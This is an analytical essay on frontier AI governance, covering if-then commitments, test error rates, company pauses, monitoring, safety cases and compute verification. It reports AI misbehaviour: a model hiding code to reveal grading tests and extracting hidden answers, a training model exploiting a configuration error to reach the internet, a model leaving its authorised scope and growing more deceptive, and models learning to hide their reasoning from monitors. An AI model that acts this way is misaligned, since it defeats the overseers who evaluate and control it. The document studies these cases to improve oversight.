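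Google DeepMind's version was less specific. It listed dangerous capability levels and possible measures but did not match the measures to the levels. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release "or implement additional protocols". Sixteen companies had meanwhile promised to produce similar frameworks by a summit in France in early 2025.

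In April 2025, OpenAI reduced the capability levels in its framework to two, High and Critical (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Before release, a model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development. The 2023 version required a particular score once safeguards were in place, whereas the new version requires that the safeguards be sufficient, which leaves more to the company's judgement. OpenAI also stopped using the framework for persuasion risks, and put a model's ability to copy itself or undermine safeguards in a group of risks for further research.

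The company decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders oversees the framework and recommends which safeguards to require. Outsiders can test some models, but usually only if the developer cooperates. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations by METR, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR accepts no payment for this work, which removes one conflict of interest.

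Karnofsky never expected voluntary promises to be enough. He hoped that companies would try the idea for a year or two, auditors and industry standards would follow, and governments could then turn the practices that worked into regulation. California's SB 53 is a step in that direction, but outside audits in the United States are still mostly voluntary.

### One model and three readings

Suppose that in June 2026 a company had promised to stop training once a model's 50% time horizon reached 40 hours. That month, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

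The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | 40-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not met |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Met |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Met |

None of the three methods for scoring attempts in which a model cheats is clearly right. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding all such attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

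A better-drafted commitment would state in advance how to score cheating. It could also count the trigger as met if any part of the confidence interval reaches 40 hours. Under that rule, even the lowest reading would just have met it. But a rule this cautious would often stop models that were well below 40 hours, and no drafter can anticipate every way a test might fail.

Even so, METR did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion seems reasonable, but METR had to rely on judgement because the chosen measurement had failed.

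METR's evaluation also relied partly on information from OpenAI, the company being evaluated. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Misbehaviour is an equally awkward trigger. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated so openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR might worry more about a later model that appeared to behave much better, since it could have learned to avoid detection. A company that had promised to pause if it caught a model deceiving people might therefore detect less deception as the danger grew.

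### How often a test misleads

Even a fairly good test can often be wrong. Suppose 20 of every 100 models have crossed a dangerous line, and the test catches 80% of those but gives a false alarm for 10% of the rest.

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the line | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Did not cross it | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

A positive result is right in 16 cases out of 24, or 67%. A negative result misses a real crossing in 4 cases out of 76, or about 5%. If *p* is the share of models that have crossed the line, *s* the share of those that the test catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

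Chance that a positive result is right = *sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

Chance that a negative result is wrong = (1 − *s*)*p* / [(1 − *s*)*p* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)]

These chances change as AI improves, even if the test stays the same:

| Share of models that have crossed | Positive result is right | Negative result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

Early on, when few models are dangerous, most alarms are false, and a company that pauses for each one will soon want to change the rule. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Later, when many models are dangerous, a negative result is much less reassuring. By then, people may have learned to ignore alarms and trust negative results, which is the reverse of what they should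 do.

Requiring a second positive test before acting would reduce false alarms. If the two tests had the same error rates and their errors were independent, a double positive would be right 94% of the time. But the company would miss 36% of the dangerous models instead of 20%. The errors may not be independent, for instance if the model can recognise both as tests.

How much test error is tolerable depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do. Suppose a pause does 1 unit of harm and would prevent all the harm from a dangerous model. If 20% of models are dangerous, pausing is worthwhile after a positive test if the harm prevented would exceed 1.5 units, and after a negative test if it would exceed 19. Someone who puts that harm at 1,000 units should want a pause whatever the test result. Karnofsky concedes that the framework probably cannot be cautious enough for people who think the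 risks are huge and imminent.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

A company can also correctly measure that a trigger has been met and still decline to act. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's unconditional promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

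In 2024, Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause, which would release a company if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. Without that clause, a careful company might have to stop while a careless rival went on to build the dangerous model, and the careful company would lose its influence over how the industry develops.

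Companies are most likely to invoke the exception when competition is fiercest, which may also be when the most dangerous models appear. Suppose three companies are within two months of one another, and each has promised to pause only if it is clearly ahead. None of them has to pause, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. Each could instead promise to pause if the other two do, but someone would have to check that they had paused. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to verify and enforce such commitments, because commercial pressure tends to overcome voluntary restraint.

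### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI slowed its work several times in the second half of 2026, at considerable sacrifice. Its decisions show how much it relied on a pre-set trigger and how much on judgement at the time.

| What OpenAI held back | What prompted it | Did a pre-set trigger decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Work on its new model Astra that fell short of stricter security rules, from 7 August | Tests could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Largely |
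| Two weeks of training on models intended for release, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in, Astra's test results and rapid research progress | Partly |
| Public access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, from September | OpenAI's confirmation that Astra had reached the Critical level | Partly |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days from 20 September | A model in training got onto the internet | Apparently not |
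| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Apparently not |

The clearest case for triggers is that they let a developer define danger before a valuable model is at stake. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused the non-compliant work without waiting for proof. Its framework had already defined that level. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.

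The two-week pause depended more on judgement, since only one of OpenAI's three reasons for it concerned a threshold in the framework. The company stopped *reinforcement learning*, training that rewards a model for good results, while it strengthened its security and monitoring. It postponed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the pause to a general commitment to step in when capabilities outpaced safety. That commitment is too broad to count as a trigger because it leaves the company to decide when the condition has been met.

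OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and released it two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The release complied with the framework, which allows release once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. But OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were sufficient, which is the kind of question a trigger was supposed to settle in advance. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, although separate filters may have caught some of those.

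In September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days after a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since adopted a standing rule that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A separate control can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

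OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. The 2025 framework sets thresholds only for capabilities, such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons. A model's disobedience could therefore count as a sign of inadequate safeguards, but OpenAI does not appear to have held Astra back because it crossed a threshold for disobedience.

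These cases are evidence against the claim that companies never slow down voluntarily, but weaker evidence that they will do so when it matters most. Four of the five followed a break-in that had publicly embarrassed OpenAI and drawn Congress's attention, and the fifth, the August restriction on Astra, also came within weeks of it. The two training pauses of known length lasted two weeks and 11 days. Outsiders also hear about the pauses that companies announce, but rarely about those that managers considered and rejected.

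The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. The changes announced so far mostly make the rules stricter, including more monitoring and a proposal for structured safety documentation before training continues. But a company that can rewrite its rules when its models reach a threshold can also loosen them, as Anthropic did.

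### Automatic response or judgement

Sarma and colleagues advise against treating signs of AI progress as triggers for a fixed response. They point out that AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when a model crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

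Thresholds are hard to specify, as METR's three readings show. The history of ignored milestones is a less persuasive objection to these commitments, because no government had promised to act when a model passed an exam. That history is at least as much evidence of what happens without a commitment as it is evidence that commitments fail.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post defending pre-set triggers, describes a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause AI development if a system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. AI systems have since done such things or come close, and development has continued. People who would once have been alarmed have grown used to it. The post concludes that companies should pause now, as if they had made the commitment in 2020.

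Hindsight weakens the argument, because someone writing in 2026 already knows which triggers models have met. Someone drafting commitments in 2020 might have chosen different triggers, or defined deception so broadly that a fairly harmless model met the condition. Still, the basic worry seems right. If people decide afresh each time, they can keep accepting models that each look only a little worse than the last.

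Anthropic's change of policy complicates both sides' arguments. It supports the defenders' claim that restraint gives way under commercial pressure, but the restraint in this case was a written promise. A written trigger does not bind a company that can rewrite it, though it does let customers, employees and legislators see the retreat and object.

Despite their reservations about triggers, Sarma and colleagues recommend some concrete ones for reassessing a plan, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Both would be hard to observe now because METR's tasks are limited and developers are secretive.

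The disagreement is therefore mostly about what should happen after a trigger is met. An automatic response makes sense where a false alarm does little harm, as with OpenAI's 30-minute rule. For an expensive measure, such as stopping a large training run for months, the rule could instead require a decision by a fixed date and set a default in case nobody decides. A law might, for instance, bar a developer from releasing a model that reaches the trigger until an outside evaluator has cleared it. Officials would still use their judgement, but a delay would no longer allow the release to go ahead.

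### Whether different companies' commitments fit together

Each company's framework mainly governs that company's own models. Mengesha describes a coordination gap in these policies, which concentrate on preventing harm and give much less attention to what companies, cloud providers and governments would do together if prevention failed. The policies also treat each hazard separately, and Mengesha finds no explicit triggers for cases such as a model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself, or a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory.

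Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in to its systems before OpenAI had concluded that its own agents were responsible. Older fields have agreed in advance how to report or classify such incidents. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so that officials do not have to argue about terms during an emergency.

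Uncertainty about other people's plans can discourage precaution. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money together to avert a simulated climate disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to avoid the disaster. Each player doubted that the others would pay. AI companies are in a similar position, because they disagree about where the dangerous thresholds lie and cannot see how their rivals would respond.

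Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague. A precise trigger reduces managers' freedom and reveals which trade-offs they would accept. Ambiguity helps them bargain with regulators and competitors. The company bears the burden of preparing, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

Mengesha proposes a public *Scenario Response Registry*. A government body would publish a set of possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and public agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts, such as two organisations each expecting the other to shut down a model. Companies with good plans could get access to government contracts or public computing power. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed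 to act when their own trigger was met.

The bond is the most doubtful part. Somebody would have to prove that the trigger had been met, which can be hard, as it was with GPT-5.6 Sol. A company with money at stake would also have a reason to choose a trigger it was unlikely to reach. The filings need much less agreement than the bond. Mengesha thinks that openness about plans might improve coordination substantially even without a legal duty to carry them out. A government could begin with a few scenarios and no bonds, and it would then learn before a crisis which companies had no plan.

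## Using technical safety progress in governance plans

A company's plan for shutting down a dangerous model helps only if the company can tell that the model is dangerous and can carry out the shutdown. Many other measures for governing advanced AI also depend on technical results that researchers have only partly achieved. For each measure, a planner needs to know which result it relies on and what to do if that result is not available.

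| Technical result | Governance step that relies on it | If progress stalls | What can stand in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Deciding which models to restrict | Officials restrict harmless models or miss dangerous ones | Trial use by a small group, incident reports, wider safety margins |
| Alignment methods | Letting AI systems act with little supervision | Nobody can justify giving the systems broad access | Narrow permissions, human approval of important actions |
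| Monitoring | Letting developers train and use models they do not fully trust | Misbehaviour goes unnoticed until it does harm | Isolation from the internet, more human review |
| Misuse safeguards and model security | Releasing a model that has dangerous abilities | Criminals get the same help as everyone else, or steal the model | Access for vetted users only, screening of DNA orders, faster software repairs |
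| Verification of agreements | Limiting training in several companies or countries at once | Each party has to trust the others | Controls on chip sales, short agreements, inspection by consent |

Most of the measures that can stand in for a technical safety method need no scientific breakthrough, but they make AI slower to build or less useful. A company therefore has a commercial reason to claim that the method already works.

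### Evaluations

An error in an evaluation affects every later step, because the result determines which rules apply to a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. Staff discovered the failures during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of entire tasks, and then restored limited access.

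A rule that allowed general release after the original tests would have missed these failures. Limited use served as a second test, but it works only for failures that a company can notice and undo.

Evaluations of the worst dangers are weaker still. None of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues assessed gave strong grounds to expect its results to hold in real use. Tests that observed whether a model deceived people produced better evidence than tests of what a model knew about itself, so regulators who have to choose should require the deception tests. Even behavioural tests can produce results with several incompatible readings, as METR found with a model that cheated.

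### Automated alignment research

Alignment research has had more encouraging results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their scores and code before trying again. The researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents to check whether improvements carried over to a new test.

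The score was the share of the distance to perfect behaviour that the training had covered:

Gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 85% has closed 75% of its gap to 100%. The researchers combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark. Closing 90%, 90% and 0% of three gaps therefore scores zero, although the ordinary average is 60%. This kept agents from neglecting the hardest benchmark.

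Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The agents' top methods also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The comparison with human researchers overstates the agents' advantage. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. This compares the agents' best work with average human work, and Anthropic puts the advantage over the best human proposal at 20%. The 28 researchers, who covered seven of the ten failures, had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents tried roughly 150 methods, and because the scores are noisy, the highest one tends to overstate how well its method works.

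Chen and colleagues accept these points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and researchers. Their price figures are more informative. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher about $150. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reported that agents outperformed people in an earlier experiment, where the problem was to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

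The side effects deserve more attention than they get in the headline result. The agents had to preserve the models' general abilities, but the check could only detect a drop of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points, so it ruled out a collapse in ability but not a noticeable decline. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is a promising sign that a weaker model could help align its successor. However, the two models were only two points apart on an index of general capability (156 and 158), and Sonnet 5 was optimising the training data for the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure. Nobody tested whether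 the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

A regulator could reasonably use these results to set shorter deadlines for correcting a known, measurable failure. They give much less reason to expect quick fixes for failures that nobody has noticed, because the agents need a benchmark to improve on. Chen and colleagues also warn that harder failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

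Alignment can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor (quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Approval of one model should therefore not automatically extend to its successor.

### Monitoring, safeguards and security

Monitoring lets a developer work with a model whose alignment is uncertain. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's automated monitors add about 20% to the computation being monitored. At that rate, monitoring $100 million worth of model use would cost $20 million, which is substantial but affordable for a leading developer.

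OpenAI has found its newest model's written reasoning less dependable for monitoring, and it says more generally that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A law that required developers to read their models' written reasoning could therefore provide less protection over time, even if every company complied.

Developers can help keep a model's reasoning useful for monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports a recommendation that automated graders should not see this reasoning during training. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks could learn to write reasoning that hides what it is doing. OpenAI also measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour in each model, during training and before release. A regulator could ask for that measurement, which would still be meaningful if the company changed its monitoring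 method.

If monitoring fails, isolation can partly replace it. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. But this slows research. In August, many tasks were waiting for the company to move them to more secure computers. Isolation can also fail, as the September escape through a configuration error showed.

Safeguards against misuse have improved but are still incomplete, as Astra's imperfect refusals showed. A government that wants the public to have such a model therefore has to rely on other filters or limit the dangerous abilities to vetted users. These measures depend on security against theft, because someone with a copy of the model can run it without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

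### Verifying limits on computing

An agreement to limit training needs a way to check that nobody is secretly training more than it allows. Inspectors would first have to find the chips, using sales records and signs such as electricity consumption. They would then have to work out how many operations the chips had performed and whether these trained a new model or served the users of an old one. The same chips can do both, so inspectors could not tell which by counting chips.

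Under one proposed check, the developer saves copies of the model during training and reruns randomly chosen stages in front of an inspector. If the declared data and program do not reproduce the saved copies, the declaration is false. The check would not detect training at an undeclared site, and an inspector who sees the data and program could steal valuable secrets.

How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a hidden site could finish a forbidden training run. Suppose an agreement forbids runs above 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One chip then completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so reaching the limit takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

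| Chips at the hidden site | Days to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 |
| 30,000 | 96 |
| 100,000 | 29 |

Inspectors who searched every 90 days could catch the two smaller sites before they finished training. They might miss the largest site's run, although a site that large should be easier to notice. Better algorithms would shorten all these times. If developers learned to train an equally capable model with a third of the operations, the 30,000-chip site would need only about a month. The parties would have to revise the limit and the inspection schedule together.

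Rival governments have had little chance to try any of this, since the United States and China have not agreed to inspections.

Limits based on capability would be at least as hard to verify. OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

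Checks inside a single company are further along. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. The team will examine whether training encouraged this behavior, whether strong tests provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

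Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are just unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals weaken its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the scheme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. The scheme also depends on OpenAI's consent, and if a treaty relied on similar consent, a party with something to hide might withdraw it.

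### Safety cases

A regulator who receives results on evaluation, alignment and monitoring still has to decide whether together they show that a model is safe enough. A *safety case* is a document that explicitly argues that it is. Anthropic uses the definition from Britain's institute, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A model might therefore have a good safety case for work on an isolated computer but none for work on the open internet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

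OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out how the company wants the process to work:

1. The training team argues that the run is safe, covering alignment, isolation and monitoring.
2. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the team has to answer it.
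3. Senior leaders review the case, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect.

The dissenting report and the individual vetoes are the best parts of this proposal, because they give somebody the job of finding faults and the power to act on them. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Auditors would get enough access to check the claims, but no veto. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a company could follow them and still release the finished model carelessly. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

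OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that it may be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, since new behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability. Anthropic had earlier judged that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and hoped instead for a clear argument that ideally puts an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. thezvi doubts that OpenAI's process would be enough but thinks it would greatly improve on current practice if fully carried out. That seems right, provided that regulators look for flaws in a safety case instead of accepting it as proof of safety.

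### Governance methods may weaken as AI improves

Some writers on AI governance argue that its methods tend to fail just as they become most important. Liability works when a court can establish who caused the harm, but this gets harder as systems act more independently and more companies contribute to each one. Auditors have more trouble judging a system whose work they cannot follow. Limits on computing power should last longer because chips are physical and inspectors can count them, although better algorithms gradually weaken these limits too.

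Evidence from 2026 gives this argument some support. New models have become too capable for METR's tasks, a long-running model failed in ways its developer had not tested for, and OpenAI reports that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. On this view, a government should treat its rules as temporary and have a replacement for each ready before it fails. When a large jump in capability is approaching and nobody has tested the existing rules at that level, a pause to improve them may be worthwhile even if it looks excessively cautious at the time.

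But some methods could improve along with AI. Cheap agents can already correct known alignment failures, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Whether governance weakens overall depends on whether AI improves faster than these methods, which are at a disadvantage because they mostly work on problems people already know how to measure. Planners can use the general argument without settling it, by asking what advance in AI would defeat each rule.

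### Writing rules that outlast a technique

A rule lasts longer if it requires developers to achieve a result and provide evidence of it, but lets them choose the method. For example, a regulator could require developers to detect a stated share of serious violations by their models, rather than to monitor the models' written reasoning. An outside tester could plant violations and count how many the developer caught. If a developer's models stopped revealing their plans in writing, the developer would have to find another method or fail the test.

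Small companies may prefer a checklist to rules of this kind, because they lack the staff and data needed to prove a result. A regulator can help by publishing a list of accepted methods, as long as using one does not excuse a company from achieving the result. Somebody also has to keep the tests up to date. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027. It would have the knowledge to do this, but also an interest in tests its founders can pass.

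Technical claims should also have an expiry date. If a developer shows in January that its monitor works, the evidence concerns January's models, not the more capable ones it may have by July. Xavier recommends reviewing AI controls every three or six months, with each review covering incidents, near misses and changes to the model. The developer should have to renew its claim early if it releases a more capable version or somebody finds a way round the safeguard. If it does not renew the claim in time, any permission based on that claim should lapse.

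If each claim expired after three months, it would need four renewals a year, and the few assessors could not examine every renewal thoroughly. It would make sense to keep the shortest periods for claims that could lead to a catastrophe if they were wrong.

Governments can depend less on any one safety technique by funding several. This may matter more as AI does more of the research. When Chen and colleagues' agents proposed methods to stop models from giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, 98% of the methods used the same published technique. When the researchers accepted only novel methods, the results in simulated conversations were much better for one failure and worse for another. Novel methods are therefore not always better, but if most laboratories use similar agents, they may all neglect the same alternatives. Governments could fund approaches that look less promising today but would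 fail for different reasons.

Finally, the plan should state in writing what happens if the technique fails. While its largest training run was on hold in August, OpenAI used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. A government could make such pauses a general rule by naming the evidence a developer needs, the activity that must stop without that evidence, and the official who decides when the activity may resume. The fallback should not depend on the technique that has failed. If officials plan to rely on closer monitoring when alignment is doubtful, they also need a plan for a model that is both badly aligned and hard to monitor.

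### How much several safeguards add

Developers often combine imperfect safeguards so that each catches what the others miss. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests, a filter checks its answers, and a monitor watches its actions, and each stops 90% of attempts when it is working. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of the time, a single cause disables all three. During that time every attempt succeeds, and during the other 95% the safeguards work as before:

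0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

About 51 out of 1,000 attempts now succeed, instead of one. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would only reduce that to about 50, whereas halving the time the shared cause is present would reduce it to about 26. Finding out what the safeguards have in common is therefore much more useful than adding another one like them.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the research agents, the monitor that approved their code and the reviewer that confirmed suspected cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewer confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly where agents retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky score. That figure would not reveal a blind spot common to all three. A clever attacker, or a model trying to escape detection, would also look for a shared weakness deliberately,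 so the probability of a shared failure in ordinary use may underestimate the risk.

A regulator could require developers to list the models, data, staff and computer systems that more than one safeguard depends on, and have a tester disable each in turn. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it should not rely on isolation alone. It now relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain, and more on alignment once the model has wider access.

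### Can a rule require a result nobody can measure?

Rules based on results could have little practical effect, because the most important result is that no catastrophe happens. A company cannot test that directly, and a record without failures is weak evidence of safety when a single failure could be disastrous. Realistic evidence about the most dangerous AI abilities may also never exist.

Regulators can measure intermediate results, such as how many planted violations a monitor catches. Suppose it catches all 59 in a test. If it missed 5% of such violations on average, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the regulator can be fairly confident that the miss rate is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the monitor would have to catch about 3,000 planted violations without a miss.

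This makes the requirement meaningful for common failures, but only if the planted violations resemble real ones and the model cannot tell them apart. Rare failures need far more tests, and the tests will not include kinds of failure nobody knows about. So the objection holds for the worst cases. In those cases, rules should restrict what the system can reach until better evidence exists, rather than be treated as measures of safety. Internet access and control of other machines should be among the first things withheld. Requiring a named technique would not solve the problem either, since nobody could measure whether the technique prevented a catastrophe.

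### Does safety progress justify going faster?

Better safeguards can increase total risk if companies respond by building and releasing more. Suppose each use of an AI agent in a sensitive job carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident, and a company allows 100 such uses. It should expect 0.1 accidents. If a new safeguard cuts the risk per use to 1 in 4,000 and the company then allows 1,000 uses, it should expect 0.25 accidents, more than twice as many as before, even though each use is safer.

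OpenAI writes that safety "is what allows progress to go further", and it proposes limits on superintelligence that could be raised as confidence in safety techniques grows. Such limits give developers a good reason to pay for safety research, since success would earn them permission to continue. Without that reward, a company under commercial pressure might spend the money elsewhere.

The arrangement also has to work in the other direction, and OpenAI's pauses and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra show that it sometimes does. But OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards, and this is its main argument for shared standards. A government that accepts the exchange could limit the total expected harm from a company's models instead of the risk from each use, and loosen those limits only after outsiders had reproduced the safety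 result.

OpenAI's proposals leave out most of the enforcement this would require. Its text on superintelligence leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have. In September it called for international standards on measuring capability, overseeing automated research and reporting incidents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the company said these standards would not automatically create licences, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements. Unless a government added such requirements, the developer would still decide when it was confident enough in its own safety methods to go faster.

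## Plans for different levels of political will and alignment difficulty

The harder alignment turns out to be, the longer a developer should wait before building a more capable system, but whether it does wait depends largely on political will. If alignment is easy, a few months of careful work by one company may be enough. If it is very hard, rival governments may have to hold back development together for years. Planners do not know how hard alignment will be or how much restraint they will be able to get.

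### Why nobody knows how hard alignment is

Some researchers expect today's alignment methods, such as rewarding a model for answers that people rate highly, to keep working on much more capable systems. Others think developers will need methods that are still experimental, such as detecting a model's plans in its internal activity. The most pessimistic think that alignment will require a fundamentally new approach, or that no approach will work.

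Experience with current models cannot settle how difficult alignment is, because a method may work only while people can still check the model's work. Anthropic has described a procedure that would produce some evidence. Staff would audit a model several times during training, using many methods in parallel. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment does not seem tractable.

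Planners would learn more from repeated failure than from success. Suppose they think alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that a model passes the audits 90% of the time if alignment is easy and 60% of the time if it is hard, because some misaligned models hide their faults. A pass would lower the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to only 40%, while a failure would raise it to 80%. Planners could therefore see a long run of good results and still need a plan for the hard case, particularly if models were getting better at recognising audits.

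Alignment difficulty also determines how much restraint is necessary. If alignment work needs N years, and dangerous systems will arrive in T years at the current pace, then:

Extra time needed = N − T, or zero if T is longer

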